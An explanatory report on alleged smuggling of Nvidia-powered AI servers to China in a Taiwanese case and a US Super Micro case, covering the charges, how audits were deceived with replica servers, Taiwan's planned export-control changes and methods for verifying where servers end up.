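No verdict had been reported by mid-November. SETN's 16 November article about Nvidia's approach to Taiwanese officials described the nine only as charged. The Keelung prosecutors' office told SETN it knew nothing of that approach. Ho and Lu made their admissions during the investigation, and no plea in court by any of the nine has been reported.

It is also unclear who remains in custody. Several defendants were in detention without outside contact when prosecutors filed the charges in August, according to TaiwanPlus. After an indictment, the trial court can detain a defendant for up to three months. For offences this serious, it can then extend the detention up to three times before the first verdict, by two months each time. The initial period would have ended around late November, so by early December the court should have either extended the detentions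 or released the defendants, with or without bail. Without a verdict, anyone held since the indictment would have to be released by around late May 2027.

The origin of the investigation could become an issue at trial. 三立新聞網 reports that the case grew out of a drug inquiry, which would help explain why the coast guard led the searches. Taiwanese law limits the use of communications that investigators intercepted for a different case. The report does not specify whether the first leads came from wiretaps, but if they did, defence lawyers could try to have them excluded. The phones and account books that investigators seized in May would be harder to exclude, provided the searches were lawful.

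## Making unauthorised AI chip exports a crime in Taiwan

Taiwan's government plans to make it a crime to send AI servers to China without permission, but had not done so by early December 2026. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed the plan in October but gave no start date. On 6 December his ministry was still "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips", according to *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. The ministry gave no details and did not answer AFP's questions.

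The new rule will come too late to apply to the nine people charged in Keelung. Its wording will determine whether prosecutors in a similar case could charge the export itself as a crime, and how many shipments the charges could cover.

### From listed companies to all of China

Taiwan's earlier controls targeted specific buyers. In June 2025 it blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, so that Taiwanese companies needed government permission to do business with them. The US had been telling Taiwan for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

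A blacklist works reasonably well against a large company that cannot easily change its identity, but much less well against smuggling, because officials have to discover a trading company before they can list it.

On 9 June 2026 the ministry published an updated list of controlled entities, TechNews reported. Unnamed people had told Bloomberg that the ministry was considering much broader limits, which would cover every customer in China and probably chips above a certain level of processing power, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). They said Taipei had not decided how closely to follow the American rules. Responding to the news on the evening of 9 June, the ministry confirmed only that it was consulting Washington about controls on advanced chips.

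A week later Kung told legislators that his ministry had begun amending the relevant laws. According to TechNews, he said it first had to reach agreement with other bodies, including the finance ministry, which runs customs.

In October Kung told Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to the control list, which would make shipping them to China a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, as reported in the Liberty Times' *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* gave the penalty as up to five years in prison, a fine of around US$92,500, or both. The act already sets these maximum penalties, so the government plans to apply an existing crime to more goods.

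On 4 November, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the ministry also planned to align its regulations with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule.

### What Taiwan promised in the trade agreement

Kung and his ministry attribute the change to the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Taiwan and the United States signed on 12 February 2026. Taiwan had already made the commitment when the Keelung case became public three months later, though the case may have added urgency.

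The main terms are in Article 5.2. Taiwan agreed to:

- align with US export controls and ensure that they are not "backfilled or undermined"
- adopt further measures against the diversion of advanced chips and computing equipment to "covered nations", which are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran
- align its rules with American ones, particularly the Foreign Direct Product Rule for semiconductors
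- enforce its controls through both administrative and criminal proceedings
- begin the legal reforms needed for broader "catch-all" controls and for controls on intangible technology

A catch-all control covers unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are going to a prohibited use or user. The agreement calls for catch-all controls based on national security concerns beyond weapons of mass destruction. Such a rule could apply to a new AI chip before the ministry had added it to the list.

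Article 5.2 sets no deadline or performance threshold, and it does not define alignment with the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The United States needs that rule to claim authority over goods made abroad, but Taiwan already has authority over anything that leaves its ports. Alignment could mean covering the same products and customers as the American rule, or trying to control the goods after they reach another country.

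In *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal* (2026), Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argues that the commitment on diversion is meant to close re-export routes through third countries as well as to control Taiwan's direct exports. He also notes that companies had done much of the work of enforcing American rules in Taiwan, and that the agreement makes both governments responsible for enforcement.

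Taiwan must submit the agreement to its legislature before it takes effect, according to the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Reports of the ministry's December statement describe the agreement as signed and do not mention legislative approval. The ministry could still add AI servers to its control list, because the Foreign Trade Act already gives it that power. Broader catch-all controls would probably need new legislation.

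### What has been adopted

Some headlines described the plans as if they were already in force. IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China* (2026), for example, is about a proposal. The position in early December was:

| Measure | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed to do business with Huawei and SMIC | Adopted, June 2025 | Government blacklist |
| Updated list of controlled entities | Adopted, 9 June 2026 | Ministry's publication |
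| AI servers and advanced chips added to the control list | Planned, no date | Kung, October 2026 |
| Up to five years in prison for sending them to China | Planned, no date | Kung, October 2026; existing penalties in the act |
| Limits on every customer in China | Reported | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| A performance threshold | Reported, no figure given | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Alignment with the Foreign Direct Product Rule | Promised to Washington; reported as a ministry plan | Trade agreement; Digitimes |

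None of the reports describes a published draft. The ministry said in the December statement that it was discussing its plans with companies and had held 18 sessions in 2026 to remind businesses of Taiwanese and foreign export rules (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*).

### Which chips and servers to cover

If Taiwan uses the American measure of total processing performance, the two obvious thresholds are 4,800, where the US licence requirement begins, and 21,000, below which the United States may now approve sales to China case by case. The B300 is well above both, so either would cover the servers in the Keelung case.

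The choice of threshold matters more for the H200, which scores a little under 16,000. Smuggling H200s from Taiwan to China would become an export crime with a threshold of 4,800, but not with one of 21,000. With the lower threshold, a company with an American licence to sell H200s to a Chinese customer would also need a Taiwanese permit. The ministry could deal with that by granting a permit to anyone who holds the American licence. Neither threshold would cover the weaker H20, even though it also needs an American licence.

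A list of product names would be easier for customs officers to use than a performance threshold, because they can read a model number at the port but cannot measure a chip's performance there. However, the list would go out of date with every new product. The ministry could put a threshold in the regulation and publish the names of models known to exceed it.

Kung's description covers servers as well as chips, so a defendant could not argue that he exported a computer and not a controlled processor. The threshold would still need to apply to each processor separately. Eight H20s have a combined score of about 19,200, so a rule that added the scores together would control a server even though each of its chips scores well below 4,800.

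### Which destinations to cover

Adding servers to the control list would affect far more than trade with China, because exporters need a permit to ship listed goods to any country. Taiwan's exports reached US$78.48 billion in May 2026, up 51.7 per cent from a year earlier, largely because of demand for AI hardware, according to IntelliNews. Exports to the United States rose 47.9 per cent and those to Southeast Asia 90.8 per cent. If every AI server needed a permit, most of the paperwork would concern lawful sales. The ministry could reduce it by issuing permits that cover many shipments or by exempting trusted exporters and destinations.

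To make unauthorised exports to China a crime, the ministry also has to make China a restricted region for these servers. If it added servers to the list of goods but left the list of regions unchanged, an unauthorised shipment to Shanghai would lead to a fine rather than criminal charges.

The ministry would also have to decide how to treat Hong Kong and Macau, because Taiwanese law, unlike the American export rules, often deals with them separately from the mainland. A Taiwanese rule that named only the mainland would not clearly cover a shipment whose last proven stop was Hong Kong.

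Bloomberg's sources described limits on customers "in China". These might also fail to cover Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia, which the American rule covers.

### Re-export and proof of knowledge

It is unclear how the Foreign Trade Act would treat goods that go to Indonesia first. A court could consider where the exporter meant the goods to end up, or only the country they were shipped to from Taiwan. Criminal courts should not stretch a statute against a defendant, so it would be safer for the government to state in the rule that the final destination counts.

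Criminalising unauthorised exports would still not let Taiwan prosecute everyone along the smuggling route. Its Criminal Code generally applies to offences that citizens commit entirely abroad only if the minimum sentence is at least three years, and the export crime has no such minimum. Prosecutors could charge someone who planned the onward shipment in Taipei, but would find it much harder to charge a trader who bought the servers honestly in Jakarta and later decided to sell them to China.

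Prosecutors would have to prove that the exporter knew where the goods were going, though under Taiwanese criminal law it is enough that a defendant foresaw the result and accepted it. Deliberately ignoring warning signs could meet that standard. Carelessness would not be enough for a prison sentence but can still lead to an administrative fine.

The government could make carelessness easier to prove by specifying what an exporter must check. In July, the legislature's Legal Bureau, which advises lawmakers, recommended that controls begin before a transaction, to prevent transshipment through third countries, according to the Epoch Times' *防堵第三地轉運 法制局籲建交易前管理制度* (2026). If sellers had to obtain a lease and proof of the electricity supply before signing a contract, a company without those documents would have little excuse. Requiring criminal defendants to prove their ignorance would be much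 harder to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

### Which of the alleged exports would be crimes

Suppose that B300 servers had been on the control list, and China had been a restricted region for them, before the first machine left Taiwan. The result for each group of servers would then depend on how the rule dealt with indirect shipments:

| Servers | Alleged route | Rule covers only direct exports | Rule covers known final destination |
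|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Directly to China | Crime | Crime |
| 50 | Through Indonesia | Fine | Crime |
| 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Fine | Crime |
| 56 | Stopped in Taiwan | No completed export | No completed export |

The narrower rule, which leaves out re-export, would treat 58 of the 74 servers that allegedly reached China as administrative matters. It would therefore miss most of the conduct that led the government to act.

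Prosecutors would need evidence of what each defendant knew when the 50 servers sent through Indonesia left Taiwan. The evidence against Flying Tiger's managers could be strong, since they allegedly had a Chinese buyer before they shipped the second batch. The customs broker would be harder to convict if he knew only of a customer in Indonesia. The argument over Chang of Nvidia would still be about what he knew.

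The export offence in the Foreign Trade Act also does not cover attempts, which are crimes in Taiwan only where the statute says so. A new control list would not change that. Unless the legislature also made attempts punishable, the people responsible for the 56 servers that customs stopped could avoid the export charge because the servers were never exported. Prosecutors could still bring charges over the false documents.

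The maximum prison sentence would be no higher than the five years that prosecutors are seeking for four of the defendants. But prosecutors would not have to show that Nvidia or Super Micro lost anything, and proving that loss is the weakest part of the present case. They could also ask the court to fine Flying Tiger as a company. Each shipment might count as a separate offence, and the 74 servers left in at least four shipments, so the combined sentence could exceed five years.

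### The arguments over the new controls

Washington argues that it cannot enforce its rules in Taiwan by itself. American officials can penalise a company that depends on US technology or the US market, but they cannot search a warehouse in Keelung. Even if a small trading company has little to lose from American penalties, its managers would have good reason to fear prison in Taiwan.

One objection is that Washington keeps changing the policy it wants Taiwan to support, as it did with the H20 and the H200. A Taiwanese exporter could risk prison for a sale that the United States permits a few months later. This is a good argument for linking Taiwanese permits to American licences, but it is weak for the B300, because Washington has not relaxed its controls on that chip.

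The Taiwanese government says it needs more legal tools and does not want Taiwan to become a transshipment route. It has also acknowledged outside pressure, with Kung saying in October that some measures would "correspond to American ones" because of the commitments in the trade agreement. The agreement gives Taiwan a financial reason to comply, since Washington promised lower tariffs and said it would consider Taiwan's progress on security measures when deciding on further exceptions.

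Critics may therefore ask whether Taiwan is still making its own decisions. In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026), a Taiwan-based researcher suggested that Taiwan review the companies Washington listed before 2022 to find gaps in its own controls, without automatically adopting every American listing. Taiwan could apply the same approach to chips by adopting the American threshold now and reviewing later changes before they took effect in Taiwan, although any delay would leave the two systems temporarily different.

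Taiwan has also had trouble keeping to its own export restrictions. In 2025 it limited chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy, then reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors, The Straits Times reported. The government can reasonably argue that a permanent control on smuggling is different, but companies may still wonder how consistently it would enforce the new rule.

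Manufacturers are concerned about cost and delay. When the June proposal became public, shares in Gigabyte fell as much as 3.2 per cent and those in Asustek 4.4 per cent. The new American licence rules for Southeast Asia give some idea of the possible disruption. Sun Media reported that Gigabyte has held back some server orders for the region while it waits for licences, and that the region accounts for 20 to 25 per cent of its server business. Gigabyte said overall demand had not fallen.

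A ban on unlicensed sales to China should cost honest manufacturers very little revenue, because US rules already prohibit those sales. The industry's stronger objection is that permits would delay legal exports to other countries. How serious the delays are will depend on how many destinations require permits and how quickly officials issue them, and the ministry has not yet explained either.

Liu Meng-chun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warned that businesses must now deal with two incompatible sets of security rules, Sun Media reported. His colleague Wu Chia-hsun said that China had adopted new measures against foreign sanctions in April, and that Taiwanese engineers based in cities such as Shanghai could face enforcement or limits on leaving the country. A Taiwanese permit system would not protect them, and might increase the risk by making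 their employers' refusal to supply China look like Taiwanese policy as well as compliance with American law.

Beijing objects to Taiwan's cooperation with American controls. After Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC in 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the island's ruling party of "kneeling" to the United States and said this would "only hurt and ruin Taiwan's interests". Taipei rejects China's claim to the island and says the controls serve its own security.

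The economic part of Beijing's warning is more serious. More than 80 per cent of Taiwan's exports to China are chips and parts for electronics, according to Sun Media, so China could retaliate by disrupting a trade much larger than the one in restricted AI servers. But this would also hurt Chinese manufacturers that need those parts, which gives Beijing a reason to choose narrower measures, such as action against particular companies or their staff in China.

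## The US case over servers sent through Thailand

In the United States, the conduct that Taiwan plans to criminalise already carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years. On 19 March 2026, two months before the Keelung case became public, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the three sent servers with Nvidia chips to China through a Southeast Asian company, which Bloomberg later identified as a Bangkok firm. One defendant has since pleaded guilty, another denies the charges and awaits trial, and the third has not appeared in court.

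### The charges

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a US citizen who was 71 when indicted, co-founded Super Micro in 1993. He sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, worked in the company's Taiwan office. US prosecutors call him a general manager there, while Super Micro (2026), in its first statement on the case, called him a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer". Chang and Sun are Taiwanese citizens.

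The indictment has the same three counts for each of them, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*:

| Charge | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|
| Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act | 20 years |
| Conspiring to smuggle goods from the United States | 5 years |
| Conspiring to defraud the United States | 5 years |

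A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors must prove that each defendant knowingly joined the plan, but not that each one handled every shipment. The third charge can apply even if the government lost no money, because it also covers deceiving a government agency to obstruct its work. It therefore fits the allegation that the defendants tried to trick Commerce Department inspectors.

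The Southeast Asian buyer, which prosecutors call Company-1, allegedly bought about US$2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. That figure covers everything Company-1 bought, but news reports often give it as the value of the goods smuggled to China. The headline *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) is one example. The only figure the Justice Department gives for goods that reached China covers a few weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least US$510 million worth of servers allegedly went there. For the rest of the period, it refers only to "massive quantities".

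The Department of Justice did not give a total number of servers. In a second release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which is almost certainly too low. If a server with eight processors cost between US$300,000 and US$500,000, US$2.5 billion would have bought between 5,000 and about 8,300. The US$510 million alone would have bought at least 1,000.

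### From American factories to China

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at Company-1 what to order, and Company-1 placed the orders as though it would use the servers itself. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

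As with the Taiwanese shipments through Japan, the papers could have been wrong only about the final destination. At the time, US rules did not require a licence to send these servers to an honest buyer in Thailand, but neither the defendants nor Super Micro had the licence needed for China.

The servers contained B200, H100 and H200 processors, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). Prosecutors limit the US$510 million figure to machines assembled in the United States. That part of the case is legally simpler because they can treat those machines as American exports without relying on the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The relaxation of the H200 rules in January 2026 does not help the defendants, because the alleged exports took place earlier and without a licence.

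### Warnings inside Super Micro

Super Micro's compliance team had doubts about Company-1 long before the arrests. Company-1 brought in nearly US$100 million of revenue in the quarter ending June 2024 and was at one point Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer, according to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), which drew on the indictment. The rapid growth led Super Micro to audit Company-1 and pause shipments in October 2024. The compliance team paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold.

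The US$510 million in alleged diversions began late that month and averaged US$170 million a week over about three weeks, more than twenty times the weekly average in the June 2024 quarter. A pending US rule would have required permits for AI chips going to Thailand, but the Trump administration scrapped it before it took effect. The rush alone proves little, because an honest buyer might also have hurried to beat the deadline. But such a large increase straight after a compliance hold was a good reason to find out where the servers would run.

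A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so even 5,000 of them would need about 50 megawatts before cooling, nearly 30 times as much as the 130 servers in the Taiwan case. Company-1's electricity bill would have shown whether it was running anything on that scale.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, controlled access during audits and helped produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. If so, the compliance team had noticed the problem but lacked the power to act on it. Liaw was a founder and, from December 2023, a director, so an employee who blocked one of his largest customers would have needed support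 from someone Liaw could not overrule.

### The replica servers

The compliance team ordered another review in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers had gone to China and the defendants had filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, replicas that did not work. One of Super Micro's auditors did not look at them. According to Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged*, a CNN report on the indictment, Sun photographed and filmed the replicas for this auditor, who was elsewhere enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

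Several days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, Bloomberg reported. Quartz (2026) instead describes a directive. The difference could matter because a company can legally refuse a request but not a binding order. The hold was still in place when prosecutors filed the indictment.

In December 2025 the department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and put the machines back in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

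Gerut wrote in March that the replicas were also used to fool this inspection. The Justice Department describes only "an attempt to pass" it and has not said what the inspectors concluded. The inspectors had reason to be suspicious because their own agency had asked for the hold four months earlier. There is better evidence that the replicas misled Super Micro's audit, although the auditor who stayed away relied on pictures, and a second, "friendly" auditor may not have needed deceiving.

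### What a count of boxes can prove

An inspector can't confirm that boxes contain servers by counting them and checking their serial numbers against Super Micro's delivery list. Matching numbers show only that somebody has labels with the right numbers, perhaps the original ones. A missing box or a wrong number is much more informative because the buyer then has to explain it, so these checks can expose a careless diversion even though they can't rule out a careful one.

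Opening some of the boxes can help an inspector detect replicas, provided she chooses which ones to open. If half the boxes held replicas, the chance that five picked at random would all hold real servers would be about 3 per cent. If only a tenth held replicas, she would have to open 29 to have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding none. In this case, the defendants had allegedly sent away nearly all the real servers, so opening one box at random might have been enough to find a replica.

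But she would also have to recognise a replica. The outside of a server is mostly sheet metal and easy to copy, but the processors are not. To check, she could open the case or plug the machine in. The second test does not need a data centre's electricity supply, because servers contain a small management computer that starts on standby power and can report the machine's serial number. Comparing that number with the sticker is a much better check than reading the sticker alone.

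Even genuine photographs are weaker evidence than a visit, because the photographer chooses what to show and a picture of a row of boxes does not establish where or when it was taken. An auditor who cannot travel could ask for a live video call and choose during the call which boxes to see.

The inspector should have asked why the servers were still in boxes, and asked to see the data centre intended for them. Company-1 had supposedly bought the servers to use them, and a boxed server earns nothing while newer models reduce its value. A delay of a few weeks is normal when a data centre is not ready, but thousands of servers in storage months after delivery suggest that the buyer either planned badly or never meant to run them.

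### Who Company-1 might be

US prosecutors have not named Company-1. On 8 May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, identified it as OBON Corp., a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI effort. The same people said that some of the servers had gone to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, one of several end customers. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the report. Bloomberg noted that US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing.

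Besides the unnamed sources, import records give some support for identifying OBON as Company-1. Bloomberg compared the records with the indictment and found that OBON's purchases under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause, recovered in 2025, rose sharply in April and May, and slowed again before the August audit. The purchases are unlikely to have matched the indictment through several rises and falls by chance. However, the records do not show what happened to the servers after they were imported. Bloomberg published no comparable evidence about Alibaba.

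OBON registered in June 2018 as a company trading, importing and exporting computers, with capital of 100 million baht (about US$3 million), according to the Thai newspaper Thairath. Registered capital does not show how much a company can spend, but purchases of US$2.5 billion by such a firm would still be a reason to ask who was providing the money, as Nvidia could have asked about Flying Tiger.

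OBON has not answered the allegations publicly. Bloomberg found OBON's phone number disconnected and got no reply to an email, and staff at the company's official address refused to let a reporter in.

Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that OBON said it had created, was the first Thai company to become an official Nvidia cloud partner. Its chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, had previously run OBON. He told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI and could not comment on it, but that Siam AI was "not involved in this". The company later said that it followed American export rules and did not share an office with OBON. A person familiar with Siam AI's operations said that OBON was one of several firms that supplied it with servers. If so, at least some of OBON's servers may have gone to a genuine Thai user.

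A repost of Reuters' *Thailand's SiamAI Denies Exporting US AI Servers to China* (2026) introduces the company's statement as a denial of "US accusations", but no American authority had publicly accused Siam AI, and Bloomberg's sources named OBON.

Alibaba broadened its denial after the story first appeared. In Hawkins and Lindberg's version, *US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, the company denied any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and any part in the alleged smuggling, but did not directly say whether it had ever used banned Nvidia chips in China. In the later version, a spokesperson added that Alibaba did not use such chips in its data centres and never had. This directly contradicts Bloomberg's sources, and no public document settles the dispute.

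A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment. The US government had planned or considered export controls on chips for Thailand three times before May 2026 without adopting them. The licence requirement came only in November.

### The defendants since March

Sun first pleaded not guilty but changed his plea on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. He admitted four counts, one more than in the March indictment. The added count is conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), which summarised a Reuters report. That account dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, while Freifeld, also of Reuters, wrote "around 2024", citing the indictment. The earlier date may come from a new charging document that prosecutors filed for the plea.

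| Defendant | Last reported position |
|---|---|
| Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; trial in March 2027 |
| Sun | Pleaded guilty in October 2026; sentencing in September 2027 |
| Steven Chang | Had not appeared in court as of October 2026 |

The dates for Sun come from *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Sun is due to be sentenced about six months after Liaw's trial is due to start. American courts often delay sentencing a defendant who has agreed to testify, so that the judge can take his help into account, but nobody has reported that Sun's deal requires him to testify. A jury cannot treat Sun's guilty plea as proof against Liaw, although Sun could testify about what Liaw knew and did.

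The court postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, an order to hand over evidence to the jurors who decide whether to bring charges. The lawyer argued that the subpoenaed documents could help the defence, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). This is plausible because much of the case concerns the company's internal decisions. E-mails showing that other managers approved the sales for legitimate reasons, for example, might support Liaw's account.

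Bloomberg reported in a later version of its May story that Steven Chang had pleaded not guilty, but he could not have entered a plea without appearing in court. The earlier version said only that he was not in custody, which fits the other reports. American courts do not start a criminal trial without the defendant, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan. If Chang is in Taiwan, he may never stand trial unless he chooses to travel.

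### Super Micro's internal investigation

Super Micro put Liaw and Chang on leave on the day of the indictment and ended Sun's contract. Within days it had cut all ties with the three, and Liaw had resigned from the board. It also appointed Deanna Luna acting chief compliance officer. In April its independent directors began an inquiry with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and forensic accountants from AlixPartners.

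On 20 August Super Micro announced that the inquiry had found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had left. The company also said the inquiry had not found that Super Micro "directly sold" controlled products to "known" restricted parties or locations. But a diversion normally goes through a buyer who looks acceptable, so this finding leaves open how many of Super Micro's servers reached China indirectly. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and those of "a selection" of other customers, and the company did not say how they chose those customers.

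The inquiry also led Super Micro to dismiss some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. The company did not say how many. In May the chief executive, Charles Liang, had said that nobody at the company was involved except those in the indictment. The dismissals suggest that the failures went beyond two people, but they do not necessarily contradict Liang, since an employee can break a compliance rule without knowing about a smuggling scheme.

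An earlier inquiry had also missed the alleged scheme. In 2024, after the auditor EY resigned, a director reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls or knew of a diversion. According to prosecutors, sales to Company-1 were already under way by then, but it is unclear whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1. Sampling transactions can reveal a widespread problem, but the sample should include the customers whose orders have grown fastest.

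Super Micro's directors have adopted all the recommendations of the 2026 inquiry, though the company has not published them. American authorities are still investigating. According to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026), the grand jury subpoena covers the company's compliance programme and internal controls as well as Liaw's case. Super Micro has also disclosed inquiries from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Bureau of Industry and Security and foreign authorities. As of October, the company was not a defendant. American law allows prosecutors to charge a company for crimes that employees commit partly for its benefit, and prosecutors consider the quality of its compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it.

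### How the two cases compare

| | Taiwan case | US case |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Nine, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro sales managers | Three: a Super Micro co-founder, an employee in its Taiwan office and a contractor |
| Processors | B300 | B200, H100 and H200 |
| Declared end user | Flying Tiger, in Taiwan | Company-1, in Southeast Asia |
| Alleged route | From Taiwan to China directly, through Indonesia, or through Japan and Hong Kong | From the United States through Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China |
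| Main alleged deception | An unsuitable site, shown before delivery | Replica servers, shown after delivery |
| Alleged size | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | US$2.5 billion in sales, of which at least US$510 million reached China within weeks |
| Charges | Forgery, breach of trust and securities offences | Conspiracy to break export law, smuggle and defraud the government |

The American case is much larger than the Taiwanese one. Company-1's purchases came to nearly 40 times the ordinary price of the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case. The servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 came to almost eight times that price.

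The inspections failed at different stages. The visitors to Chief Telecom came before there were any servers to examine, while the auditors in the American case came after delivery and could have tested the machines. A company that relied on only one kind of visit could still be fooled by the other deception.

US prosecutors also have an easier legal task. They do not have to show that Super Micro lost anything, which the Keelung prosecutors must show for breach of trust. They charge an agreement rather than a completed export, so a shipment that customs stopped could still count against the defendants, which it could not under Taiwan's export offence.

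The think tank FDD (2026) called the American case a major law enforcement success. The arrests and the hold on shipments support that view, but the hold came only after most or all of the US$2.5 billion in sales. Taiwan's investigation began with a much smaller trade and recovered 56 of the 130 servers. No comparable recovery has become public in the American case.

### Whether the cases are connected

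No prosecutor has publicly alleged that the two groups worked together, and no defendant appears in both cases. Both cases involve Super Micro servers, and Steven Chang and the two Super Micro sales managers charged in Keelung all worked for the company's Taiwan operation. They probably knew of one another, but that is not evidence of a common plan, and their reporting lines are not public.

The cases also overlap in time. The visit to Chief Telecom took place on 10 September 2025, weeks after the Commerce Department asked for the hold on Company-1. Chinese buyers may have turned to Taiwan when the supply through Southeast Asia stopped, which might help explain why Flying Tiger's managers later found new buyers so quickly. The hold cannot explain how their scheme started, because they had allegedly begun recruiting insiders before it.

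Super Micro may have connected the two investigations by helping both. On 1 July 2026 the company said that it had been giving information to the Taiwanese authorities "for several months". Taken literally, this means it began cooperating before the first searches in May, and perhaps close to the time of the American indictment. Its review of sales after the arrests in March could have led it to Flying Tiger. Even if it did, the two problems could still have separate causes. Showing a common scheme would require evidence of a shared broker, Chinese buyer or source of money.

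The defendants from Nvidia and Supermicro in Taiwan are a manager and two sales managers. The senior executive is Liaw, whom only the United States has charged, and no Nvidia employee is a defendant in the American case. Some descriptions of the suspects mix up the two cases. For example, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026) says that Taiwan charged "high-level executives" from both companies.

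The name Company-1 can also cause confusion because US prosecutors reuse it. In another case over servers supposedly meant for Thailand, the Department of Justice uses it for the firm from which a defendant named English tried to order the servers. One order, placed in October 2023, included 600 servers with controlled chips. The chipmaker could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

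## Checking where servers are after delivery

Smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate that Tavenner (2026) cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, in an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The 74 servers that allegedly left Taiwan contained 592 processors, about 0.13 per cent of that estimate. At eight processors per server, Company-1's purchases in the American case would have contained between 40,000 and 67,000. Even if all of them had reached China, which US prosecutors have not alleged, they would be at most 15 per cent of the estimate.

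### How researchers estimate the total

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in computing, uses indictments and news reports to estimate the number in two ways. The first estimate is based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, and the second on the volumes handled by sellers inside China. Epoch AI reasons that every smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold, so each estimate is a check on the other. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a plausible value for each uncertain quantity and records the range of resulting totals.

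The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Feldgoise told Tavenner that investigators and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum, but that nobody knows how much smuggling remains hidden. The true total would be twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90 per cent is.

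### Going back to the site

The inspectors at Chief Telecom saw an empty room. Inspectors can check on a later visit whether the servers arrived and stayed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that they get the serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of their hosts in advance. The names matter because one defendant in the American case allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. At the site, inspectors should also look for tampered labels.

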